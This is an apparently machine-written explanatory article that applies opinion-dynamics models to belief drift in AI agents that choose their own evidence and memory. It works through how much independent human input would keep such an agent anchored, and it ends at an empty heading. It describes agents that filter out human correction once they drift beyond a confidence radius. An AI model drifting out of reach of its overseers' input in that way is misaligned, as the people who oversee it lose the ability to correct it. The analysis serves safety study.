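# Can independent human input keep AI agents from drifting into self-reinforcing beliefs?

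## Agents that choose their own evidence, and the models used to study them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of files or database entries that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. An agent with both search and memory chooses much of its own evidence, and can be called a "self-curating agent". It words the queries, opens some of the results, records part of what it finds, and retrieves some of those notes weeks later. Its beliefs influence each of these choices, and therefore what evidence it sees next. Over time this can produce belief drift, a cumulative change in the agent's beliefs that no new evidence about the world justifies.

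Input from people is the obvious way to correct this drift. If some outside material reaches the agent whether or not the agent would have chosen it ("uncurated input"), the agent no longer selects all of its own evidence. It is harder to say how much uncurated input would be enough. Much of the relevant theory is decades older than language models and comes from opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how people who influence one another change their views.

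### How beliefs select evidence

OpenClaw is software that runs a language model as a personal assistant and keeps its memory in plain text files (OpenClaw, *Memory overview*). Suppose a user asks such an assistant to follow the research on caffeine and health. On Monday the agent happens to open three articles about heart trouble, and it writes in the day's notes that caffeine looks risky. On Tuesday the software loads those notes at the start of a new session, so the agent starts from that belief and searches for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) takes this pair of queries from work by Leung and Urminsky, who found that people, too, often choose search terms that narrowly reflect their hypothesis. The search engine then returns the part of the literature that fits the searcher's hypothesis, though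 no one meant to filter it.

The evidence an agent has selected can become part of its long-term memory. By default, OpenClaw runs a process called "dreaming" at 3 a.m., which picks short-term notes for a long-term file that loads at the start of later sessions. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* lists the weights used to rank the notes: 0.30 for how well the note has matched past retrievals, 0.24 for how many signals it has gathered, 0.15 for the variety of queries that brought it up, 0.15 for freshness, 0.10 for recurrence over several days and 0.06 for the density of concepts in it. None of the six measures whether the note is true, so a note on heart risk can score well largely because the agent keeps looking it up.

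The designers addressed part of the problem by having the software remove recalled notes from conversation transcripts, so the agent cannot relearn its own memories as new information. The software also keeps untrusted text out of long-term memory. This is a sensible guard against planted instructions, but it leaves the owner's words and the agent's own notes as the main sources of the agent's lasting beliefs.

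Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, writes the general pattern as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input xₜ, reads the relevant part R of its memory Mₜ, and takes an action aₜ based on these and its goals gₜ. The model and its instructions make up π. The update U then rewrites the memory using the input, the action, the environment's response oₜ and any reward rₜ. Memory and actions therefore affect each other, and Du points out that a single bad entry can pollute the store for many steps. In a self-curating agent, the action is often a search, which also determines the next input.

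The strength of the feedback loop depends on who controls the agent's memory. Some systems follow fixed rules, such as deleting every record after a set number of days, regardless of its content. Others let the model decide what to keep. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes files that Claude creates, edits and deletes. The interface automatically adds an instruction to look through these files before doing anything else. Claude has therefore judged every entry at least once before the entry returns as context.

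### Error, narrowness and rigidity

"Drift" can refer to three problems: error, narrowness, and rigidity. If an agent's views on a question are placed on a scale from 0 to 1, and the truth is 0.6, error is the distance between the average of those views and 0.6. Narrowness concerns the variance around that average, and an agent is too narrow when its views cover only a small part of what the evidence allows. An agent is more rigid the less a new piece of evidence moves the average.

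An agent can easily have one of these problems without the others. If its notes all sit between 0.58 and 0.62 on a question where good evidence supports anything from 0.3 to 0.9, its average is right but its range is far too narrow. Another agent may hold a wide range of views that centre on 0.3. A rigid agent may be accurate and broad today and go wrong only when the world changes. The problems also need different remedies. A steady supply of human reports at 0.6 would reduce error without adding breadth, while opinions from random strangers might restore breadth but leave the average unchanged.

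Recent work on agent memory describes mechanisms for both error and narrowness. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, where a faulty rule in memory affects what the agent does, from reproduction, where the agent draws lessons from that behaviour and writes the faulty rule down again. *KEEPER* (2026) uses "self-consistency bias" to describe how a wrong claim survives each rewriting of a memory that already contains it. Narrowness can come from summarising alone. Du describes an agent that condenses its history every few days. A rare instruction from the first day, such as never to call the production database directly, may survive one round of compression but tends to vanish by the third, leaving a generic account of the past without the exceptions.

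*Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way an agent's memory can become rigid. Some systems rank memories by how useful they have been. New entries have no track record, so the system rarely retrieves them, they never build one, and the old entries continue to dominate. Wu and colleagues break this cycle by sampling, so that the system sometimes retrieves uncertain entries. When their agent fails, it also consults a stronger model, then that model with tools, and a human expert only as a last resort. In their experiments, another language model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, took the place of the human expert.

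A change of belief is not in itself a fault. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations between users and models, distinguishes revision, in which evidence changes the user's belief, from drift, in which the model's nudging changes it. The two look alike from the outside. The same distinction applies to an agent's own beliefs, and drawing it requires knowing what evidence the agent received.

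### Four rules for changing an opinion

Models of opinion dynamics simplify this by representing each agent's opinion as a number. There are n agents, agent i has opinion xᵢ(t) in round t, and a fixed rule computes the next round's opinions from the current ones.

In the DeGroot model every agent moves to a weighted average of everyone's opinion, its own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

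The weights are never negative, add up to 1 for each agent and stay the same from round to round. The agents usually end up agreeing. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause) shows that they do so from any starting point if every two agents give some weight to a common third agent. Real groups, however, often stay divided, and in 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked what one would have to assume to get a lasting split. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) traces much of the later work to that question.

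One answer is stubbornness. A stubborn agent influences others and never changes its own opinion, and two of them who disagree are enough to prevent consensus. The Friedkin–Johnsen model makes stubbornness a matter of degree, with a pull of strength gᵢ back to the opinion the agent started with:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)]

With gᵢ = 0 this model is DeGroot averaging, and with gᵢ = 1 the agent never changes its opinion. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people start with opinions of 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third listens to nobody. Plain averaging would bring all four to 75, the third person's opinion. When they are also pulled toward their initial opinions, they settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75.

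The other answer is bounded confidence: an agent takes account only of opinions within a set distance of its own. That distance is the confidence radius, ε. In the Hegselmann–Krause model each agent moves, in every round, to the plain average of all opinions within its radius:

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of xⱼ(t) over every j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

The agent's own opinion always counts among them. The Deffuant–Weisbuch model, which Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, introduced, replaces the general meeting with chance encounters. Two agents with opinions x and x′ meet at random, and if they differ by less than ε, each moves part of the way towards the other:

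x becomes x + μ(x′ − x), and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′)

Here μ lies between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the two agents meet in the middle. If their opinions differ by more than the confidence bound, neither changes. Both models repeatedly average opinions under bounded confidence. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) explains that they differ in who communicates with whom.

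None of the four rules contains a term for the truth. Because each new opinion is an average of old ones, a group that follows these rules can never leave the range of opinions it began with. If everyone starts too low, everyone will stay too low unless the group gets input from outside.

### A split, worked by hand

In one example, six agents follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule with ε = 0.2. Each starts with an opinion within 0.2 of its neighbours' opinions, so a chain of mutual influence connects all six.

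| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Round 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Round 2 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

In round 1, A and B both average 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, which gives 0.30. C also reaches D, so it averages 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, which gives 0.375. The other half mirrors this, so D moves to 0.625. C and D were the only link between the halves, but they moved apart because each averaged in two neighbours from its own half and only one from the other. The gap between them is now 0.25, which exceeds ε, so they no longer influence each other. In round 2 each half averages only within itself. The group has then reached a fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged.

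Hegselmann and Krause prove that a split of this kind is permanent. *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (Song, Fontan and colleagues, 2026) restates the general result that opinions settle after finitely many rounds, and that any two final opinions are either identical or more than ε apart. The split doesn't require a gap in the middle of the starting row, since six opinions spaced exactly ε apart also never reach consensus. With ε = 0.2 and starting opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the row breaks in the fifth round and ends in two groups near 0.33 and 0.67. The opinions at the ends move inwards and cluster with their neighbours, and each cluster then draws in the opinions within ε of it.

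Suppose the truth in the table's example is 0.5. The average over all six agents is 0.5 throughout, so a poll of the whole group would show no error, yet every agent ends up wrong by 0.175. Within each camp the spread is zero. The agents are also rigid, in that evidence can move them only if it is fairly close to what they already believe. A new report at 0.5 would still move A, B and C, but one at 0.6 is 0.275 away from them and has no effect.

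In larger groups, the radius determines the outcome. Hegselmann and Krause gave 625 agents random opinions between 0 and 1. With a radius of ε = 0.01, 38 separate opinions survived, with 0.15 there were two camps, and with 0.25 there was a single consensus. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2008) found in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* that the number of clusters in the random-pairs model is roughly the whole-number part of 1/(2ε). A few open-minded agents can change the outcome. When 8 of 200 agents had a radius of 0.4 and the rest 0.2, two camps formed early, but the eight kept moving between them and the whole group eventually merged.

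That result assumes that each agent's radius stays fixed. Weisbuch and colleagues also let the radius depend on the agent's uncertainty, which it estimated from the opinions it had taken in. An agent that samples only nearby opinions finds that they mostly agree with its own, so it grows more certain and takes in even fewer. With a starting radius of 0.5, which would have been wide enough for consensus if fixed, most agents ended in two clusters near 0.42 and 0.60. This may be the most troubling variant for an agent that chooses its own evidence, because filtering opinions leads it to filter them more narrowly.

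### From opinions to an AI agent

To apply these models to an AI agent, one has to decide what each part stands for.

| In the model | In a self-curating agent |
|---|---|
| An opinion | The position of a document, a memory entry or another agent |
| Confidence radius ε | How strictly the agent selects what it reads, keeps and retrieves |
| Pull to the initial opinion | Tendencies that training has left in the model |
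| Stubborn agent | A person whose views the agent does not move |
| A round | One cycle of searching, reading and rewriting notes |

The six opinions in the example could be six entries in one agent's memory. Each time the agent tidies its memory, it merges similar entries, and after two passes it has two blocks of notes with nothing in between. The opinions could also belong to six agents that read each other's posts. Published documents fit the models less well, because an article does not change when an agent reads it. In the models' terms, the article is "stubborn", and the agent can only take it into account or ignore it.

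All of this is an analogy that needs testing. Its plainest weakness is that it represents a belief as a single number. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the classical models are transparent but use only scalars and have no notion of language. Deffuant and colleagues also tried lists of yes-or-no opinions on several subjects and still found clusters, which suggests that clustering does not depend on using a single number. An agent in these models changes its opinion because another opinion is close to its own, never because someone gave it a good reason. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) contrasts this with a language model, which reasons from a description of its situation. The bounded-confidence rules also ignore the quality of evidence, so a careful trial and a rumour count equally within the radius and not at all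 outside it.

ε is the least certain item in the table. Memory search usually ranks notes by similarity of meaning, so it treats "caffeine raises the risk" and "caffeine does not raise the risk" as close matches. *KEEPER* cites a finding that this kind of search can overlook contradictions. That is a defect if the memory is meant to be consistent, but it also means that the search may return opposing views that the models would assume are filtered out. The agent probably selects more strictly when it words its queries and decides what to write down, but how strictly has to be measured. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) reviews studies with conflicting results on whether language models in groups follow any of the four rules.

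## A worked calculation: one agent and a fixed share of human input

Suppose that the agent from the caffeine example updates its belief once in every cycle of searching, reading and rewriting its notes. The belief is a number x between 0 and 1, where 1 means that caffeine is very harmful. People whose views centre on h supply a share p of the weight in each update (the "outside share"). The rest comes from material the agent chose itself. That material mostly restates what the agent already believes, but because the agent searches for risks, it comes out slightly more alarming each time, by a small bias δ. The update is then

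x(t+1) = (1 − p)(x(t) + δ) + p·h

This calculation is an illustration rather than a published result, and it uses round numbers instead of measured constants. It is useful because readers can solve it by hand and see which assumption produces which answer.

### How far the agent ends from its human sources

In each cycle the bias pushes the belief up by (1 − p)δ, and the people pull it back by p times its distance from h. The distance stops growing when the two are equal. At that fixed point,

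x − h = (1 − p)δ/p

The table shows this final error for δ = 0.01 and how many cycles an agent starting at h takes to reach half that error.

| Outside share p | Final error | Cycles to reach half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 4 |

With 5% human input, a bias of one hundredth of the scale per cycle adds up to an error of 0.19. With 1%, the agent would run to the end of the scale for almost any h. The error also takes longer to build up when the human share is small. An agent with 1% human input moves by less than a tenth of the scale in the first ten cycles, so a short test could easily miss the drift.

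To keep the error within some tolerance τ, one needs (1 − p)δ/p ≤ τ, which rearranges to

p ≥ δ/(δ + τ)

With δ = 0.01, a tolerance of 0.10 requires a human share of 9.1%, and a tolerance of 0.05 requires 16.7%. If the error must not exceed the bias of a single cycle, human input needs half the weight. The required share here depends only on the ratio of δ to τ, so nobody can name a sufficient share without estimating how biased the agent's own material is.

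"Error" in this formula means distance from h. If the people are wrong, the agent will adopt their mistake, and a larger p will keep it closer to that mistake. The share p measures weight, so one human report among twenty documents counts as 5% only if the agent gives all twenty equal weight.

The formula's result depends heavily on the bias pointing the same way every time. If the agent's material instead erred at random, upwards as often as downwards, by a typical 0.01, then with 1% human input the agent would typically be about 0.07 from h, compared with 0.99 under the steady bias. If the material exaggerated the agent's distance from h by 10% each time, any distance would shrink to zero when p was above 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, and even a tiny distance would keep growing when p was below it. The caffeine agent, which puts the word "risks" into every query, is closest to the steady bias, so the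 rest of the calculation keeps that assumption.

### The same anchor in published models

Without the bias, the rule is the Friedkin–Johnsen model for a single agent. The share p replaces the stubbornness g, and h replaces the agent's initial opinion as the anchor. Using an outside source as the anchor is an accepted reading of the model. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) allows the anchor to come from the media or other sources of communication, and notes that one can treat each anchor as an extra, "virtual" stubborn agent.

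If δ = 0, though, the agent ends at h for every p above zero, and p affects only how fast it gets there. Someone relying on the plain Friedkin–Johnsen model would conclude that even a tiny share of human input is enough. More is needed only because of the bias in what the agent selects.

The closest published model with such a bias concerns a person reading recommended news. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) puts opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. The reader's next opinion is a weighted average of a fixed prejudice, the present opinion and the latest article, which is always either −1 or +1. The recommender mostly sends articles from the side that has drawn more clicks. With weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, a prejudice of 0.30, and the less-clicked side appearing 5% of the time, the average opinion settles at 0.60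 if positive articles gain the lead and at −0.30 if negative ones do. If the articles were purely random, the average would be 0.15.

Outside input helps much less in that model. The distortion is the article's share of the combined weight of article and prejudice, multiplied by the fraction of recommendations that are not random. Raising the random fraction from 10% to 20% lowers the distortion only from 0.45 to 0.40, while in the table above the same increase in p cuts the error by more than half. The results differ because the articles in Rossi and colleagues' model are always at an extreme and pull the reader there, whereas the agent's self-chosen material is close to its present belief. An agent whose searches return mainly partisan sources may be closer to their case.

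Some evidence suggests that language models drift and then level off in this way. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far models moved from a goal during long conversations, using GPT-4.1's predictions as the reference. They fitted the change per turn as a + bD, where D is the current divergence, and estimated the level where divergence settles as −a/b. In the caffeine agent's rule, a is (1 − p)δ and b is −p, so −a/b is the error formula. Divergence levelled off in their runs, and reminding LLaMA-3.1-8B of the goal lowered its estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6.

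The match is only in form. They measured drift from another model rather than from the truth, and the drift levelled off even without reminders, so something other than outside input was limiting it. Their synthetic task also ran for only eight turns. At p = 0.01, the caffeine agent would have covered less than a tenth of its eventual distance in eight cycles.

### When the agent filters the human input too

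So far the human input has always counted. Now suppose that the agent applies its filter to people as well, and gives their input weight only while h lies within the confidence radius ε of its own belief. When h is further away, the agent's own material takes over the whole update:

x(t+1) = x(t) + δ, if |x(t) − h| > ε

The people are still writing to the agent, and their messages still arrive. They just no longer change anything.

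An agent that starts at h keeps its anchor only if the distance at which it would come to rest is no greater than ε. This is the earlier condition with ε in the place of τ, so the smallest sufficient share is

p = δ/(δ + ε)

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. At p = 0.05, the agent settles 0.19 from h, just inside the radius. At p = 0.04, it would settle 0.24 from h, but it leaves the radius first. Its distance from h is 0.1985 after 43 updates and 0.2002 after 44, and from then on human input no longer affects it. If h is 0.5, the agent reaches the top of the scale 30 updates later.

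Up to the 43rd update, raising p to 0.10 would have brought the agent back to within 0.09 of h. One update later, even raising p to 0.90 would do nothing, because the filter multiplies the whole share by zero. This is the main practical difference from the unfiltered case, in which a larger share corrects the drift at any time. Very small shares barely delay the agent's exit from the radius, which happens after 21 updates with no human input and after 23 with 1%.

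Input close to the agent's current belief can bring it back. Suppose the agent has drifted to 0.5 above h and someone supplies material that is always 0.2 below its current belief. With p = 0.10, each update lowers the belief by 0.02 and raises it by 0.009, a net move of 0.011 towards h. After 28 updates, h is within the radius again. With p = 0.04, even this input fails because the pull of 0.008 is weaker than the push of 0.0096. The share needed to bring the agent back is again just over 4.8%.

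Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, derive a similar policy for a smoother filter, in which a recommendation gradually loses influence the further it is from a person's current opinion. They prove that placing each recommendation a suitable step ahead of that opinion moves everyone in a group to the target opinion of 1 from any starting point. If the width of the filter is uncertain, the safe choice is to assume the narrowest plausible width, which is slower but still works.

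Sending everyone the same strong message can backfire. At the filter setting plotted in the paper, a constant recommendation of 0.5 brings the group to 0.5 from any starting point, but a constant recommendation of 0.9 creates a second stable point near 0.05, and a group that starts too far from 0.9 ends up there. This happens partly because, under the paper's rule, a rejected recommendation pulls opinions towards zero instead of having no effect. When the caffeine agent rejects its human input, its belief drifts because of its own bias, not because of the rejection.

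The stepwise policy is somewhat awkward as a model of human oversight because someone has to know what the agent currently believes and feed it positions that person may not hold. That is closer to steering the agent than to giving it an independent view.

Published rules that combine an anchor with bounded confidence mostly avoid this trap, because they filter the opinions of other agents but not the anchor. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, study groups in which only some members seek the truth. As Proskurnikov and Tempo write out the rule, each truth seeker averages the opinions within its radius and then mixes in a fixed value T, the truth, with a constant weight, however far T is from its own opinion. These truth seekers therefore resemble the caffeine agent before it began to filter people, and the theorems about whole groups of them depend on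 T never being filtered.

*SCIOMIND* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates policy debates among language-model agents. Each agent gives others' views less weight the further they are from its own, then mixes in an anchor with a weight between 0.05 and 0.5. This would be a form of the Friedkin–Johnsen model if the anchor were fixed, but it comes from the agent's own memory and changes with its experience. Such an anchor suits the paper's aim of imitating people who hold on to their views, but it could not correct a drifting agent.

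For example, if the caffeine agent's anchor has a weight of 0.05 and closes 5% of the gap to the agent's belief in every cycle, the agent drifts at a little under half its unanchored speed and never stops. Human sources whose beliefs move towards the agent's would have the same effect.

The word "anchor" can also mean something that has no pull. *Inertial Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (Chazelle and Wang, 2015) describes anchored systems in which each agent has a fixed part and a mobile part. The fixed part helps determine who listens to whom but never enters the average. An agent's permanent instructions might work like this if they affected only which sources it trusts.

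The threshold of 4.8% is probably too optimistic, since it is calculated as if all human input were exactly h, and real people disagree. If their reports are spread evenly from 0.3 below h to 0.3 above it, an agent that is 0.1 above h with ε = 0.2 accepts every report from 0.1 below h to 0.3 above it. The average of those reports is the agent's own position, so they seem to confirm its belief and don't correct it at all.

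Correction begins only further out, where fewer people are on the agent's far side, and by then the agent is rejecting many of the others. Averaged over many reports, the share of human input needed to stop the drift rises from 4.8% to about 27%. At that share the agent settles almost 0.3 from h, whereas without a filter the same share would keep it within 0.03. A hard cut-off is a simplification, and Grünter and colleagues point out that other researchers have questioned its psychological basis. With a gradual filter, the moment of loss would be less sharply defined.

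### How much of the human range survives

A belief can stay close to h while the material behind it becomes narrower and narrower. To track this, take the whole pool of views in the agent's memory and let V be its variance. In each cycle the agent discards some of the entries that fit least well, which leaves a fraction s of the variance. The new pool consists of a share 1 − p of these survivors and a share p of fresh human views, whose variance is V_h. If both parts have the same centre, then

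V(t+1) = (1 − p)·s·V(t) + p·V_h

and the variance settles at

V = V_h · p/(1 − (1 − p)s)

Removing only the most extreme 4% of entries from a bell-shaped pool gives s = 0.8. Without human input, ten cycles at this value leave about a tenth of the original variance. The results with human input are as follows.

| Outside share p | Variance kept, as a share of the human variance |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8% |
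| 0.05 | 21% |
| 0.10 | 36% |
| 0.20 | 56% |

The 4.8% in the first row is unrelated to the threshold of the same size. Variance is in squared units, so the loss looks somewhat milder on the original scale. At p = 0.10, the typical distance of a view from the centre is still 60% of what it is among people. Keeping half the human variance takes a human share of 16.7%, and keeping 90% takes 64%. Preserving breadth takes this much human input because the agent's selection also applies to fresh human views from the next cycle on.

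These figures assume that the agent stores human views next to its own. An agent that summarises may instead blend each human view into an existing note, with weight p. If the view and the note are independent, blending multiplies their variances by the squares of their weights, and at p = 0.10 the pool keeps 2.8% of the human variance instead of 36%. The same averaging worked well enough for reducing error, but for breadth, how the agent stores human input can matter more than how much it receives.

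The formula also assumes that the human views and the agent's own material have a common centre. If the agent's material has drifted away from h, the gap between the two adds to the variance of the pool. For example, if people's views have a standard deviation of 0.15 and an agent with p = 0.05 has settled 0.19 from h, its pool has 56% of the human variance, compared with the 21% given by the formula. The pool looks broader only because it consists of two separate clumps, one of them wrong, so a monitor that tracked variance alone would report an improvement.

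### Different shares for different purposes

With a bias of 0.01, a radius of 0.2 and s = 0.8, an outside share of 5% is enough to keep the agent responding to human input, if that input stays at a single value. The same share leaves an error of 0.19 and about a fifth of the human variance, so whether 5% is enough depends on what the input is for.

For error, the answer depends on the size of the bias relative to the tolerance, and even more on whether the bias stays in the same direction. For retention of the anchor, it depends on the size of the bias relative to the filter's radius, on how widely the human reports scatter, and on whether the filter applies to people. Acting late can be useless for retention, but not for error or breadth. For breadth, the answer depends on how much variance each round of selection removes and on whether the agent keeps human views whole. The bias does not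 affect breadth as long as the centres coincide.

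## Input the filter cannot exclude: truth seekers and random noise

Once the caffeine agent had drifted far enough to filter out its human sources, more human input made no difference unless someone tailored it to the agent's current belief. Two kinds of models avoid this because part of the input bypasses the filter and affects agents however far their beliefs are from it. That input is a steady pull toward the truth in one kind and random noise in the other. Both kinds describe groups of agents, which can again stand for several AI agents or for the entries in one agent's memory.

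### A pull toward the truth

In full, the rule that Hegselmann and Krause published in 2006 for groups with truth seekers is:

xᵢ(t+1) = αᵢh + (1 − αᵢ) · (the average of xⱼ(t) over every j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε)

Here h is the truth, no longer what people believe, and αᵢ is the weight agent i gives h. Agents with a positive αᵢ are the truth seekers. The others follow the plain bounded-confidence rule and can learn about the truth only from their neighbours. Hegselmann and Krause call this a cognitive division of labour, in which some people investigate the world and everybody exchanges opinions.

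They prove two theorems about it. According to the Funnel theorem, the whole group reaches consensus on the truth if every member has some inclination towards it, however small. Suppose everyone gives the truth, h, a weight of at least α, and let D be the largest distance between anyone's opinion and h. The opinions an agent averages are all within D of h, so their average is too. Mixing in the truth then cuts the distance to at most (1 − α)D. After t rounds, everyone is within (1 − α)ᵗD of the truth.

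This argument doesn't depend on the radius ε. A strict filter may split the group into camps for a while, but each camp still moves toward h.

According to the "Leading the pack" theorem, a single truth seeker can, under certain conditions, lead everyone else in the group to the truth.

### One truth seeker among six

*On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (Kurz and Rambau, 2018) describes a small group in which this happens. Five agents without the pull toward the truth share one opinion. A truth seeker with α = 2/3 starts exactly ε away from them, and the truth lies halfway between the two opinions. With ε = 0.2 and the truth at 0.5, the opinions develop as follows.

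| Round | Truth seeker | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.559 |
| 5 | 0.514 | 0.542 |
| 10 | 0.508 | 0.523 |
| 20 | 0.502 | 0.507 |

All six start within 0.2 of each other, so they all compute the same average, 0.567. The other five adopt it. The truth seeker gives the average a weight of one third and the truth a weight of two thirds, which moves it to 0.522. It overshoots the truth because the five neighbours on the far side of the truth outweighed its own opinion in the average.

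From then on, every error shrinks by the factor 1 − α/n, here 8/9, in each round. (These figures follow from the update rule. The formula that Kurz and Rambau print for the truth seeker places it below the truth after round 0, which does not fit the rule.)

α/n is in effect the outside share of the group as a whole. The truth seeker puts two thirds of its weight on the truth, which is only a ninth of the group's total weight, so the errors halve about every six rounds. In a group of 100 with the same single truth seeker, halving them would take about 104 rounds.

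Kurz and Rambau also point out that the other agents can easily miss the truth. If a few more of them start at 1.0 in this example, they will be 0.4 away from their nearest neighbours, which is twice the confidence radius, and will stay at 1.0 forever.

### Why truth seekers arrive anyway

Hegselmann and Krause conjectured from many simulations that truth seekers always reach the truth, even when other members of the group are not pulled toward it. They could not prove this. The simple argument for the Funnel theorem fails here because an agent without the pull may not reduce its error and can drag truth seekers away from the truth, sometimes for a long time. Kurz and Rambau proved the conjecture, and their proof works because truth seekers also move those agents.

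The proof tracks the "hope interval". Two opinions are linked if they lie within ε of each other, and the truth counts as one more opinion. The hope interval runs from the lowest to the highest opinion among the agents who are connected, directly or through a chain of links, to a truth seeker or to the truth itself.

This interval never grows, because everyone outside it is more than ε away and so has no influence on the agents inside. As long as one of its ends is much further than ε from the truth, within three rounds either an end moves inwards by some minimum amount or an agent drops out. That can happen only finitely often, so the whole interval is eventually about ε long. When its length is ε or less, everyone in it influences everyone else, and it shrinks to a single point, the truth.

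Kurz and Rambau call the agents outside the interval "lost". An agent can also start inside and drop out permanently when its last link breaks. The theorem does not cover these agents, however many truth seekers the group has.

Proskurnikov, Calafiore and Cao (2019) later showed, in *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling*, that one method covers this model and many others. They replace the exact update with an inequality: each agent's new value is at most a weighted average of the old ones. Distances from the truth satisfy such an inequality because neither averaging nor the pull toward the truth can move an agent further from the truth than the neighbours it averages. The exact weights therefore matter less than who influences whom.

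### Interrupted convergence

The process can be slow. In the first worked example, the six agents A to F split into camps at 0.325 and 0.675. If C becomes a truth seeker with α = 0.1 and the truth is 0.5, the group still splits in the first round, because C moves only to 0.388 while D moves to 0.625. D, E and F settle at 0.675 and stay there for more than fifty rounds.

During that time, C slowly pulls A and B upwards. In round 56, C reaches 0.475, just within 0.2 of the upper camp. Its next average includes all six opinions, which moves it past the truth to 0.567. Its error grows from 0.025 to 0.067 and takes more than fifty further rounds to fall back to 0.025. By then the upper camp is approaching the truth too.

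The upper camp could still reach the truth because its opinion, 0.675, lay within ε of it. If the truth had been 0.4, C would have led A and B to it but come no closer to D, E and F, which would have stayed at 0.675.

Kurz and Rambau call this pattern "interrupted convergence", and the interruption can come arbitrarily late. In an example with two agents and ε = 0.2, a truth seeker with α = 0.1 starts 0.2 above the truth, and an agent without the pull starts 0.199 below it. The truth seeker approaches the truth undisturbed for 51 rounds, until its error is below 0.001. The other agent is then within its radius, and the error jumps to 0.089. If the other agent starts 0.199999 below the truth, the jump comes after 116 rounds, and a starting point even closer to 0.2 delays it further.

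The size of the group, ε, α and the minimum weight that agents give each other are therefore not enough to bound the time to convergence, which also depends on the exact starting opinions. Anyone who tested the truth seeker after 50 rounds would conclude that it had converged. Kurz and Rambau prove that at most one such interruption can occur if the other agents are never pulled toward the truth. If those agents are sometimes pulled toward it, each can cause an interruption, so occasional contact with the truth can make the path less regular than no contact.

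In *The Total s-Energy of a Multiagent System*, Chazelle (2010) bounded the time by limiting how finely the starting opinions can differ. If these opinions and ε are fractions whose number of binary digits grows only in proportion to n, an agent can't start arbitrarily close to the edge of another's radius. After at most n^O(n) rounds, all truth seekers are then extremely close to the truth, and every other agent has either joined them or stopped moving for good.

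The result also holds when each opinion is a position on several questions at once. To prove this, Chazelle treats the truth as an agent that never moves and adds a mirror image of the whole group on its other side. The truth is then always at the midpoint of its neighbours, so a standard averaging rule would leave it in place, and general results about averaging apply.

These bounds are nearly useless in practice. The expression n^O(n) leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified, but even n^n is about 10²⁶ when n is 20. Kurz and Rambau's formulas give the six agents described above up to about 4.8 million rounds for the hope interval to shrink to a length of about ε, but it actually takes 57. The theorems establish where truth seekers end up, but simulation is a better guide to how long they take.

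### Where the guarantee fails

The proof requires influence to run both ways. If an agent influences a truth seeker but the truth seeker doesn't influence it, the truth seeker may never reach the truth. Published documents have this one-way influence on their readers. Suppose a truth seeker with α = 0.1 averages its opinion in every round with an article that is 0.2 from the truth and within its radius. It will settle 0.16 from the truth, most of the way to the article. The entries in an agent's memory fit the theorem better, provided the agent revises old notes when it adds new ones.

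The weights that agents give each other must also stay above some minimum. In a counterexample by Kurz and Rambau, an agent without the pull grows increasingly sure of its own opinion, while a truth seeker with α = 0.2 relies more and more on that agent. Under their rule, the truth seeker ends about 0.43ε from the truth even though its pull never weakens.

Differences in radius can also break the symmetry, since an agent with a wide radius may be influenced by one with a narrower radius that ignores it. Opinions in such a group may never settle, even without truth seekers. *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, 2026) constructs an example of this with six agents. AI agents built by different companies would probably have different radii, so the convergence theorems may not apply to them.

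The most demanding assumption is that truth seekers can access the truth however far their beliefs are from it. Glass and Glass compared two models of the truth's influence, and in the one with more restricted access, raising the proportion of truth seekers had little effect on whether the society converged to the truth. Adding investigators therefore helps little if the evidence reaches only those who are already nearly right.

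### Noise that merges the camps

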